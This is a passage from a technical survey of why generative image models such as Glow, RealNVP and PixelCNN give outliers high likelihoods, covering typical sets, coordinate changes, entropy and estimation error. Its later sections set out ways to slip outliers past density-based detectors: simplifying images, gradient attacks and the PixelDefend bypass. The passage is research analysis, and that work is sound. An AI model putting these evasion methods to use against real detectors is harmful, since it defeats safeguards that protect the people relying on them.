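$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

The volume term is the sum of the scales $s$, so large scales raise the likelihood. But they also magnify whatever remains after the shift $t$, and a large code has a low density. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood overall only where $-t$ predicts the hidden pixels well.

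A single pixel shows how much a good prediction is worth. Suppose that the layer's output is the final code and that the prediction misses by a typical amount $\sigma$. Apart from a constant, the pixel's average contribution to the log-likelihood is

$$s-\tfrac12\sigma^2e^{2s}$$

This is largest when $e^s=1/\sigma$, where it equals $-\log\sigma-\tfrac12$. Halving the error therefore adds $\log 2$, or exactly one bit per value.

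A hidden pixel is easiest to predict from its neighbours. RealNVP's usual checkerboard mask hides every second pixel, which leaves visible neighbours on all sides of each hidden one. The other common mask splits the image into interleaved copies, which also leaves neighbours visible. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the shifts and scales of a small RealNVP trained on images of clothing and found that it easily predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. The scales were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour, where a pixel nearly always matches its neighbours.

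When the mask removed the neighbouring pixels by hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image, the first layer predicted its half badly, but the next layers still reproduced theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. No network trained on clothing could work out the top of a digit from the bottom, so Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

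They tried two changes to make such shortcuts harder. One was a mask that works on quarters of the image, so that information has to pass through several layers before it returns to the quarter it came from. The other was a bottleneck that makes the network computing $s$ and $t$ compress its input to a few numbers. On FashionMNIST, both changes gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, and narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits without changing that of clothing. On CelebA, the changes narrowed the gap, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than faces.

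Replacing the pixels with features from a pretrained classifier helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, which had been trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 6.3% to 99.99% for a flow trained on CelebA, but only from 6.0% to 73.3% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the only weak result among six pairs. The features have almost 60% as many dimensions as the original images, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. But this detector no longer learns from normal data alone, because it relies on a classifier trained on a large labelled collection.

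The flows have the capacity to tell data sets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two clearly. But this training didn't carry over to SVHN, which was not used in training and still got likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's.

### What models of different data sets share

Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN has none. Zhang and colleagues tested directly how much of its likelihood comes from local patterns. They built a second PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. It can learn textures and edges, and the images it generates are locally consistent but show no recognisable objects. In bits per dimension, the two models compare as follows:

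| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

Giving the model more of the image as context reduces the code length by 0.13 bits per value on CIFAR-10, about 4%, and does not reduce it on SVHN. Almost everything the model has learned is therefore as useful for house numbers as for animals and vehicles. A similar local model trained on CIFAR-10's small images compressed full-size ImageNet photographs to 3.24 bits per value, better than FLIF's 3.51.

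The small saving from wider context is what distinguishes the training data, so Zhang and colleagues used it as the score:

$$\log p_{\text{full}}(x)-\log p_{\text{local}}(x)$$

Low values indicate outliers. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 96.9% on SVHN and 94.9% on CelebA, compared with 11.3% and 60.2% for the full model's likelihood. For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 7.4% to 100%. The local model's window must be small enough, because as it grows, the local model approaches the full model and the difference between them disappears.

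Schirrmeister and colleagues found the same overlap in Glow. They trained separate models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, then ranked images by the likelihood each model gave them. The rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models. A small Glow that treated each image as 16 unrelated patches of 8 by 8 pixels produced nearly the same ranking as the full models, with a correlation above 0.95.

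Schirrmeister and colleagues also separated texture from content by splitting images into frequencies. The amplitudes record how much of each frequency an image contains, and the phases record where the patterns line up, which largely determines what a person sees. When they combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, the result looked like the second image, but its likelihood followed that of the first. The correlation was above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes and less than 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

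Simple images get high likelihood partly because the models use convolutions, which process an image in small neighbourhoods. Replacing Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers made it fit FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but raised its AUROC for detecting MNIST images as novel from 15% to 81%.

Glow builds its code in three stages, from fine detail to overall structure. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped parts of the codes of two images, the part from the final stage, about a quarter of the code, determined which object appeared. The earlier stages dominated the likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, scoring images by the last stage's contribution to the likelihood alone raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.8% to 92.9%, but the AUROC on CIFAR-100 reached only 60.0%.

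A second repair, like that of Zhang and colleagues, subtracts what all images have in common. Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on Tiny Images, which gave an AUROC of 93.9% on SVHN and 66.8% on CIFAR-100. The two models have to be of the same type. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a PixelCNN++ instead gave an AUROC of 16.6% on SVHN, because PixelCNN++ improves on Glow by more for CIFAR images than for SVHN images.

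Models can prefer simple images even when their training images aren't simple. Lu and colleagues trained Glow on only the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest likelihood, and it ranked the test images by likelihood in nearly the same order as a model trained on the full set, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. An untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48. iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence, also kept its ranking after training on one image, but PixelCNN++ did not. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same preference for simple images in rectified flows, a type of continuous flow.

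### Raising the likelihood without gradients

Greying, blurring and lowering contrast all made images look more normal to detectors in earlier tests. They are only some of the ways to simplify an image without access to the model. Osada and colleagues averaged CIFAR-10 images over small blocks, which raised the code density in all five flows they tried and the volume term in the three where it can vary.

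Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, blurred CIFAR-10 images in a different way, by breaking each colour channel into at most 32 simple patterns and deleting the 28 weakest. A VAE with discrete codes gave the blurred images a lower loss than the originals. So did a non-generative detector, which measures how well one network imitates another that has random weights.

Flat inputs are also a problem outside photography. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that generative models of brain-wave recordings gave higher likelihoods to more heavily smoothed signals, and the highest to completely flat ones, which a dead electrode could produce.

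Most of these tests simplified normal images, which the detector would usually have accepted anyway. The pooled-noise test by Serrà and colleagues is closer to an attack because it starts from images the detector rejects, but a random image has no content to preserve. The tests do not establish how often a detector accepts a recognisable forbidden object after someone has blurred it.

Many outliers would probably pass a likelihood test if part of the image were made plain, because the score adds up the bits needed to encode every pixel. Suppose an outlier needs 4 bits per value, more than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph at about 3.5. An attacker covers half of it with plain grey and leaves the object in the other half untouched. If the grey half needs 0.6 bits per value, like the grey image in the tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, the average falls to 2.3. Photographing the object against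 a bare wall, or from further away, should have a similar effect. These are inferences from how the score works, and with a real model the bits would not divide so neatly between the two halves.

The attacker could probably also monitor progress without querying the detector. Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between higher likelihood under PixelCNN++ and smaller JPEG files on CIFAR-10 test images, so file size can substitute for the score. A detector that also rejects unusually high likelihoods would catch a completely flat image, but the attacker could stop simplifying earlier or add a little noise until the file size was typical again.

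## Would a perfect density model detect every outlier?

No, a perfect density model would not detect literally every outlier. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no detector that judges one input at a time can beat chance against every source of outliers, even if it knows the exact distribution of the normal data. (This is not the Zhang team that compared full and local PixelCNNs.) Suppose the normal data form a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, and the outliers are the same points moved onto a diagonal line through the centre, each keeping its distance from the centre. A plot would show a cloud and a line, but the density depends only on distance from the centre, so the scores have the same distribution in both sets and the AUROC is exactly 50%.

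Real models fail to detect outliers that people care about, such as house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles. Whether a perfect model would detect them depends on why real models fail. A good enough model would solve the problem if the cause is poor density estimation, but even a perfect one would fail if density is the wrong quantity to use.

### The densest point is not a likely sample

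The best-known argument for the second diagnosis comes from high-dimensional geometry. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, illustrate it with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{784}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$$

which is highest at the origin. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 784 squares that each average 1, so it comes to about 784, give or take 40. Nearly all samples therefore lie about $\sqrt{784}=28$ units from the origin, where the log-density is lower by about $784/2=392$ nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). The density at the origin is about $10^{170}$ times higher than at a typical sample, yet nobody will ever draw a sample near it.

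Samples rarely land near the origin because there is very little volume there. The density on a thin shell of radius 14 is about $10^{128}$ times higher than on one of radius 28, but the shell's volume is about $10^{236}$ times smaller. A sample is therefore about $10^{108}$ times less likely to land on the inner shell.

The region where samples do land is the typical set. Formally, it contains the inputs whose negative log-density is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the entropy, which is the average negative log-density. For the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions the condition is

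$$\tfrac12\big|\,\|x\|^2-d\,\big|\le\varepsilon$$

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the team that had found the SVHN failure suggested that typical sets explain it. Of the inputs they had earlier tested on a model trained on FashionMNIST, an all-black image had the highest density, but the model never generates all-black images. Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high likelihoods but never generates them. They concluded that a detector should check whether an input is typical, and so reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) based a different outlier test on the same observation.

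The codes that real flows produce don't match the Gaussian prior very well. If Glow had learned its training distribution perfectly, the codes of CIFAR-10 images would lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$ units from the origin. Choi and colleagues found that the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were all between 42 and 54, so even normal images had codes outside the typical set.

The typical set also has no obvious advantage over other sets that are just as small and just as probable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a long sequence of zeros and ones in which each entry is a one with probability 75%. The sequence of all ones is the most probable, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences are about a quarter zeros. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. A detector that used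 this new set would class the all-ones sequence as normal and the removed one as an outlier.

A typicality check based on density can also accept very strange inputs. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 is exactly 28 units from the origin, so it passes. But its coordinates average 1, while the average for real samples stays within about 0.1 of zero. If the Gaussian is centred on a mid-grey image, this point is a plain image in a slightly lighter grey. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out more generally that typicality depends on which feature one measures. The origin looks perfectly typical when judged by its average coordinate instead of its length.

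### Changing the coordinates changes the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the detector the exact density and show that it can still fail. Their argument starts from the change-of-variables rule that normalizing flows use. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses each input $x$ as $z=f(x)$, then in one dimension

$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

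Mapping $x$ to $z = f(x)$ loses no information, since $x$ can be recovered from $z$. But the density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Take a standard Gaussian in one dimension. The density is 0.399 at $x=0$ and 0.00013 at $x=4$, so a density detector would rate the second point as about 3,000 times less likely. Now let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, the probability that a sample is at most $x$. It maps the two points to 0.5 and 0.99997. The slope of $F$ at any point is the density itself, so

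$$p_Z(F(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)}=1$$

Every point now has the same density, so the detector cannot rank them. A typicality check also fails, because every point has exactly the average log-density. The same method works for any continuous density with no gaps. In higher dimensions, one applies it to each coordinate in turn, conditional on the earlier ones.

A change of coordinates can also produce any ranking of points by density. If $s(x)$ is a positive score that never gets arbitrarily close to zero, a function with slope $p_X(x)/s(x)$ produces coordinates in which the density at each point is $s(x)$. In many dimensions, changing a single coordinate is enough. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible function can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even when a flow's codes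 follow a perfect Gaussian, the outliers are not guaranteed to be the points far from the centre.

Ordinary image processing also changes coordinates, and therefore densities. Suppose a camera records brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and then saves its square root, which is close to what standard image files do. This multiplies the density by $2\sqrt{x}$ for each brightness value $x$, or by 0.4 where the brightness is 0.04 and by 1.6 where it is 0.64. An image at the higher brightness gains 2 bits per dimension relative to one at the lower. The file format alone can shift the comparison by more than the gap of 1.1 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

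Le Lan and Dinh also construct an example with ordinary pixel values. They draw 15,625 pixels, nearly all black or almost black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but these have the same density as the black ones because their values fill a region one thousandth the size. A perfect density model would reject only the dark grey pixels, which are barely visible.

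Le Lan and Dinh's argument explicitly assumes that, with unlimited data and model capacity, whether something is an outlier should not depend on how it is encoded. A practitioner could reply that pixels are a sensible choice of coordinates and that a detector only has to work in those coordinates. The proofs show that using density to detect outliers requires a justification for the choice of coordinates, but they don't show that pixels are a bad choice or explain why house numbers in particular get high likelihoods. They also don't apply directly to PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to discrete values but fails in the same way. Le Lan and Dinh respond that the choice of discrete categories is arbitrary too.

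They warn that attackers could use the construction to manipulate detectors. An attacker would need some control over the coordinates in which the detector computes the density, and someone who can only submit images doesn't have that control.

The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same number at each point. But the second density then has to describe how outliers are distributed, and density detectors were supposed to work without that knowledge.

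### A low-entropy source can win under a perfect model

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, keep the coordinates fixed and split the average log-likelihood of each source into a divergence and an entropy, as in the identity that Kim and Yoon used. With a perfect model, $p=p^*$, the divergence for normal data is zero, but outliers still score higher on average if

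$$\mathbb{H}(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)<\mathbb{H}(p^*)$$

The earlier example of two Gaussians with variances 1 and 0.25 meets this condition. The outliers' entropy is lower by $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats per value, and their divergence from the model is only 0.318 nats. The difference between these two numbers is the 0.375 advantage found earlier.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often an outlier scores higher than a normal input, since a higher average doesn't guarantee that most outliers do. If the log-likelihood of a random outlier minus that of a random normal input has mean $\mu>0$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the outlier scores higher with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. With 3,072 independent values, the example has $\mu=1{,}152$ and $\sigma\approx 40$, so the outlier scores higher at least 99.8% of the time. A perfect model would therefore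 have an AUROC below 0.2%.

This also helps explain why subtracting a second model's log-likelihood improved detection. The entropy of the outliers appears in both models' average log-likelihoods, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves only the difference between two divergences.

The argument proves that low entropy can make a perfect model miss outliers. Whether this happens with CIFAR-10 and SVHN depends on the sizes of the entropy and divergence terms, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also concede that poor fit may be part of the problem. If no house number could come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence from SVHN, and the average log-likelihood of house numbers would be minus infinity, but real models give finite and high values.

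### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues base their reply on that last point. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. They think it is reasonable to assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, since nobody would expect a house number even after infinitely many draws from CIFAR-10. The true CIFAR-10 density at any SVHN house number would then be zero, and a perfect model would reject every one. Changing the coordinates would only divide that density by a slope, so it would stay zero.

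Models that misjudge house numbers can still generate convincing images because, as Zhang and colleagues show, the error can be very small. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal images and 100 outliers that should have probability zero. A model assigns 0.01% of the total probability to the outliers, split equally, and spreads the rest evenly over the normal images. Each outlier then has probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than any normal image, so the detector ranks every outlier as more normal than every normal image. Yet the model generates an outlier only once in 10,000 draws, and the log-likelihood of normal images drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, so ordinary checks on a generative model would miss the error.

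They also trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the probability of particular outliers, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with RealNVP. Its likelihoods on normal data could remain high, though ordinary training doesn't find such solutions.

Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption about supports is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either data set makes the densities positive everywhere. That is true, but it doesn't show that a perfect model would accept house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one level out of 255, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by a root mean square of at least 20 levels per value. Encoding the house number as a photograph plus noise would take at least $20^2/2=200$ nats per value, or nearly 290 bits. Glow encodes a real photograph in about 3.5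 bits per value. The supports overlap, but a perfect model would still rank the house number far below any photograph, so it makes little difference whether the true density there is exactly zero or just extremely low.

### High density with very little mass

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, start from the fact that probability mass is roughly density times volume, so a region can have a very high density and still produce almost no samples if it is thin enough. They argue that simple images occupy such regions because they vary in fewer ways. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from it and stay among similar images.

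Their example is a three-dimensional model with two clusters. The main cluster is a flat disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is a needle, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two, and it holds a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The needle's centre is denser than the disc's by a factor of about $\delta\sigma/\varepsilon$. If $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.001$, the needle is about ten times denser at its centre but produces only one sample in a thousand.

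This explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If a model trained on house numbers assigned high density to the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, the high-density region would have a large volume and therefore a large probability mass. The model would then generate such photographs, which it doesn't. The argument doesn't explain why the thin, dense regions contain house numbers rather than something else. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows assign high density based on local patterns that most images share.

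To test the idea, they estimated the local intrinsic dimension of each image from the trained model. For a flow, this means counting the directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. Their detector rejects an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
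|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The improvement on simple outliers supports the account, and the detector didn't get worse where plain likelihood already worked, but faces remain hard to detect. The figures for the combined detector also use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, whereas someone deploying it would have to choose a pair without seeing the outliers.

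Kamkari and colleagues also compared outliers with images generated by the models. This is close to a direct test of a perfect density model, because a flow's density is by definition correct for its own samples. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against poor fit as the explanation. The result does show that a perfect density model can fail on natural outliers. But the flow's density describes the flow's own distribution, including any probability the flow has misplaced, so the result doesn't show that a perfect model of the true distribution of clothing images would also fail.

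The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that normal images and outliers don't overlap, and they accept that the model's density differs from the true density around the outliers. They add a geometric reason why training hardly penalises that difference.

### Density alone doesn't say where an input came from

Li and colleagues direct most of their criticism at detectors that use ordinary classifiers, but they also reject density as a general solution. What a detector needs is the probability that an input is an outlier. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio

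$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{outlier})}{p(x)}$$

A model of normal data gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between outliers and normal data. Suppose the normal data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs divided evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help detect a horse. One proposed solution is to model only the attributes that matter for the task, but someone has to decide which ones those are.

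A better density model can therefore be a worse detector. In one example, normal data and outliers follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, respectively. Detection with the exact density gives an AUROC of about 85.5%, because the density is also low for normal points far below 0. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far below 0 ranks larger values as more outlying and gets 92.1%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with Gaussians fitted to the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they made the fit steadily worse, detection of unfamiliar classes steadily improved.

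Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a flow. They treated a trained Glow as the true source of normal images and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted those images worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. They consider this an odd consequence of letting the supports overlap, which gives them reason to doubt that the supports of real data sets overlap. Li and colleagues see the mismatch between good density estimates and good detection as a reason to abandon density as the criterion.

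The typical-set, coordinate and entropy arguments prove that a perfect model could fail, and the estimation-error argument proves that a tiny error could produce the same result. None of them establishes the true density of CIFAR-10's source at a house number. Deciding between them for real photographs would require knowing the density in a region with no training images. I would favour estimation error for house numbers because the noise calculation gives them so little true density, but that calculation relies on an assumption about how far they lie from any possible photograph.

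## Can an outlier be altered until its likelihood looks normal?

Even if a model gives an outlier a suitably low density, a small change to the outlier may be enough to get it accepted. This depends on why the density is low. Take a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, with variance 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.01 along the vertical one. Apart from a constant, its log-density is

$$\log p(x,y)=-\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{y^2}{0.02}$$

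The point (0, 1) is 50 nats below the peak. Moving it to (0, 0.2) leaves it 2 nats below, a gain of 48. About 13.5% of normal points have a lower density than that, so a detector set to a 5% false alarm rate would accept it. A move of the same length along the wide axis, from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0), gains only 0.48 nats.

The attacker can use gradients to find the changes that raise the likelihood fastest. The log-density rises by 100 nats per unit of distance at (0, 1) and by 1 nat per unit at (1, 0). The points (0, 1) and (10, 0) are both 50 nats below the peak, but to get within 2 nats of it, the attacker would have to move the first point 0.8 units and the second 8 units. Small changes therefore work best on outliers that are displaced from the peak in the narrow directions, which in images correspond mostly to fine detail.

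### Attacks on flows in both directions

Pope and colleagues ran PGD on the log-likelihood of Glow and RealNVP, limiting how much each pixel value could change. They first tried to cause false alarms by making normal photographs look unlikely. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the average score of test images rose from 3.4 bits per dimension to 6.3 when the attack could change each value by one level out of 255. It rose to 14 with two levels, much worse than the score of 8 from uniform guessing, and to 320 with four.

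With eight levels, the average reached two million bits per dimension. A few extreme images may account for most of that, since the only example Pope and colleagues show at this setting, a frog, rose from 1.6 to 150.

RealNVP was vulnerable too. With perturbations capped at eight levels, the average score of CelebA faces rose from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 steps of PGD and to 24.9 after 50. Random noise raised it only to 5.8. The score was still climbing between 20 and 50 steps, so a longer attack would probably have raised it further.

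For the out-of-distribution attack, Pope and colleagues started from images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient towards higher likelihood. With changes capped at eight levels, a noise image reached 4.2 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow model. They describe this as comparable to normal images, although it is 0.8 above the average for real photographs.

Whether a detector would accept an image at 4.2 depends on its threshold, which they did not set. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough guide. Its PixelCNN averaged 3.02 on CIFAR-10 test images and needed a threshold of 4.68 to keep false alarms down to 1%. If Glow's scores are similarly spread, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would accept the altered noise.

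A counting argument suggests that the attack did nearly as well as any attack could. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, and let $d$ be the number of values. Probabilities add up to one, so at most $2^{bd}$ images can score $b$ bits per dimension or better. Each of these has at most $17^d$ images within eight levels of it, including itself. There are $256^d$ possible images, so a typical random image can have such a neighbour only if

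$$b+\log_2 17\ge 8,\qquad\text{or}\qquad b\ge 3.91$$

The figure of 4.2 is close to this limit, though the comparison is approximate because Glow works with continuous densities. The limit doesn't apply to outliers with structure. A photograph of a forbidden object isn't a random pick from all possible images, so it may lie within eight levels of a much more probable image.

The evidence for this attack is weaker than for the false-alarm attack. Pope and colleagues show it in example pictures for models trained on CIFAR-10 and on LSUN Bedroom, a set of bedroom photographs, but give no averages or success rates. They also start only from noise, which contains nothing anyone would want to get past a detector.

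### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard defence for classifiers. It attacks the training images and then trains the model on the results. Pope and colleagues first worked out what this does to a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all $n$ directions. The best in-distribution attack moves each point a distance $\varepsilon$ straight away from the mean. Fitting a new Gaussian to the moved points leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by a factor $1+\alpha$. With $\varepsilon$ measured in standard deviations, their exact formula is close to

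$$1+\alpha\approx\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\right)^2$$

when $n$ is large. They let this factor compound over $m$ rounds to $(1+\alpha)^m$, which assumes that each round starts from points that the previous round has already moved.

A wider Gaussian is flatter, so the same attack lowers the log-likelihood by less. However, a wider Gaussian also fits clean data worse. Doubling the variance halves the effect of the attack and lowers the average log-likelihood of clean data by 0.097 nats, or 0.14 bits, per dimension.

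The defence fails completely against a universal attack, which adds the same change to every image. Training on the altered images shifts the Gaussian's mean but doesn't change its variance, so the attacker can add the same change again with the same effect.

For Glow, Pope and colleagues compared adversarial training with a hybrid version that uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They trained with attacks of up to eight levels and 10 steps. The average scores of normal test images, in bits per dimension, were:

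| Largest change, in levels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, hybrid | Bedrooms, ordinary | Bedrooms, adversarial | Bedrooms, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

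Hybrid training only slightly worsened the score on clean CIFAR-10 images and kept it at 5.9 under the strongest attack. That is a large improvement, but it may not prevent false alarms. Changing each value by a single level still raised the average score from 3.6 to 4.7, an increase of about 3,400 bits per image. Pope and colleagues do not report how many attacked images a detector would reject at a fixed threshold.

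Their tables also don't show how the hardened models score outliers, so what follows is reasoning, not a measured result. In the Gaussian with equal variances, density depends only on distance from the mean, however wide the model is. Once the defender resets the threshold to get the same false-alarm rate on clean data, the detector accepts the same points as before, so an attacker has to move an outlier just as far even though the scores are steadier.

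With unequal variances, the defence can make the attacker's job easier. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.01, a detector with 5% false alarms accepts points on the vertical axis up to a height of about 0.24. If training on attacked points raises the model's smaller variance to 0.1 and the threshold is reset, the detector accepts them up to about 0.63. The attacker then has to move the outlier at (0, 1) by 0.37 instead of 0.76 to get it accepted.

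The same thing could happen in a flow. A model that has learned to tolerate unusual fine detail in normal images may also tolerate it in outliers. Testing this would require running the out-of-distribution attack on the hybrid model, preferably starting from recognisable images.

### An attacker who knows about the PixelCNN

The best-known adaptive tests of an autoregressive model come from the dispute over PixelDefend, a defence that uses a PixelCNN to detect altered images and repair them before classification. Song and colleagues, who proposed it, thought it would be hard to attack the PixelCNN and the classifier together. When they tried to compute gradients through the whole repair process, these vanished. Generating 100 attack images took about 10 hours, and the images didn't fool the defence. They also argued that because the two networks had been trained separately, a change that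 raises the likelihood would seldom mislead the classifier.

However, they noticed that the PixelCNN made it easy to detect changes that lowered an image's probability but not changes that raised it.

Uesato and colleagues exploited this weakness. They first confirmed the original result. With the threshold at 4.68 bits per dimension, the detector caught 99.7% of images that PGD had altered by up to eight levels to fool a classifier. They then gave the attack a second goal by minimising

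$$J(x)-\lambda\log p(x)$$

$J$ measures how strongly the classifier's output still favors the correct class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the likelihood. At the same threshold, the detector now caught 0% of the altered images. They had higher likelihoods than the originals, but the classifier still misclassified them.

The two goals probably conflict so little because a cap of eight levels lets the attacker choose among as many as 17 settings for every pixel value. The attacker can use some of that freedom to smooth away unpredictable detail, which saves many bits, and the rest to mislead the classifier.

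The repair step also failed under attack. Song and colleagues had tried to raise an image's likelihood under the PixelCNN with a standard optimiser, but it usually lowered the likelihood instead. Uesato and colleagues replaced the separate probabilities for 256 colour levels with a smooth curve over the levels, as in PixelCNN++, and gradient descent then worked. To attack the complete defence, they estimated gradients from its outputs alone. Their method shifts every pixel value slightly up or down at random, tries the opposite shift, and compares the two losses. Averaging many such comparisons gives the estimate. The attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 75% to 10%.

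Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got nearly the same result by running the repair step as usual but replacing its gradient with that of a simpler function that behaves similarly. Song and colleagues had reported that an ordinary classifier with PixelDefend was 46% accurate under attacks that changed each pixel by up to eight levels. The new attack reduced this to 9%. An adversarially trained classifier was no more robust with PixelDefend than without it.

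These attacks all started from normal images. An attacker who starts from an outlier does not also have to fool a classifier, so the whole change can be used to adjust the likelihood, but the outlier may be much further from the threshold. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can control a PixelCNN's likelihood, but not how large a change a given outlier would need.

An attacker can also use a generative model to make adversarial examples that are harder to detect. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, trained a normalizing flow, a version of RealNVP, on clean images and searched for adversarial examples near an image's latent code instead of near its pixels. The attack needed only the classifier's outputs. One detector they tested measures how far a classifier's internal features lie from those of normal images. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 98.0% against an earlier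 attack and 66.9% against AdvFlow. When the flow had random weights, the AUROC was 99.5%, so AdvFlow was hard to detect because the flow had learned what images look like. The detector was not a generative model, but the result counts against the assumption that attacks must leave the region of normal data.

### Misleading a VAE's encoder

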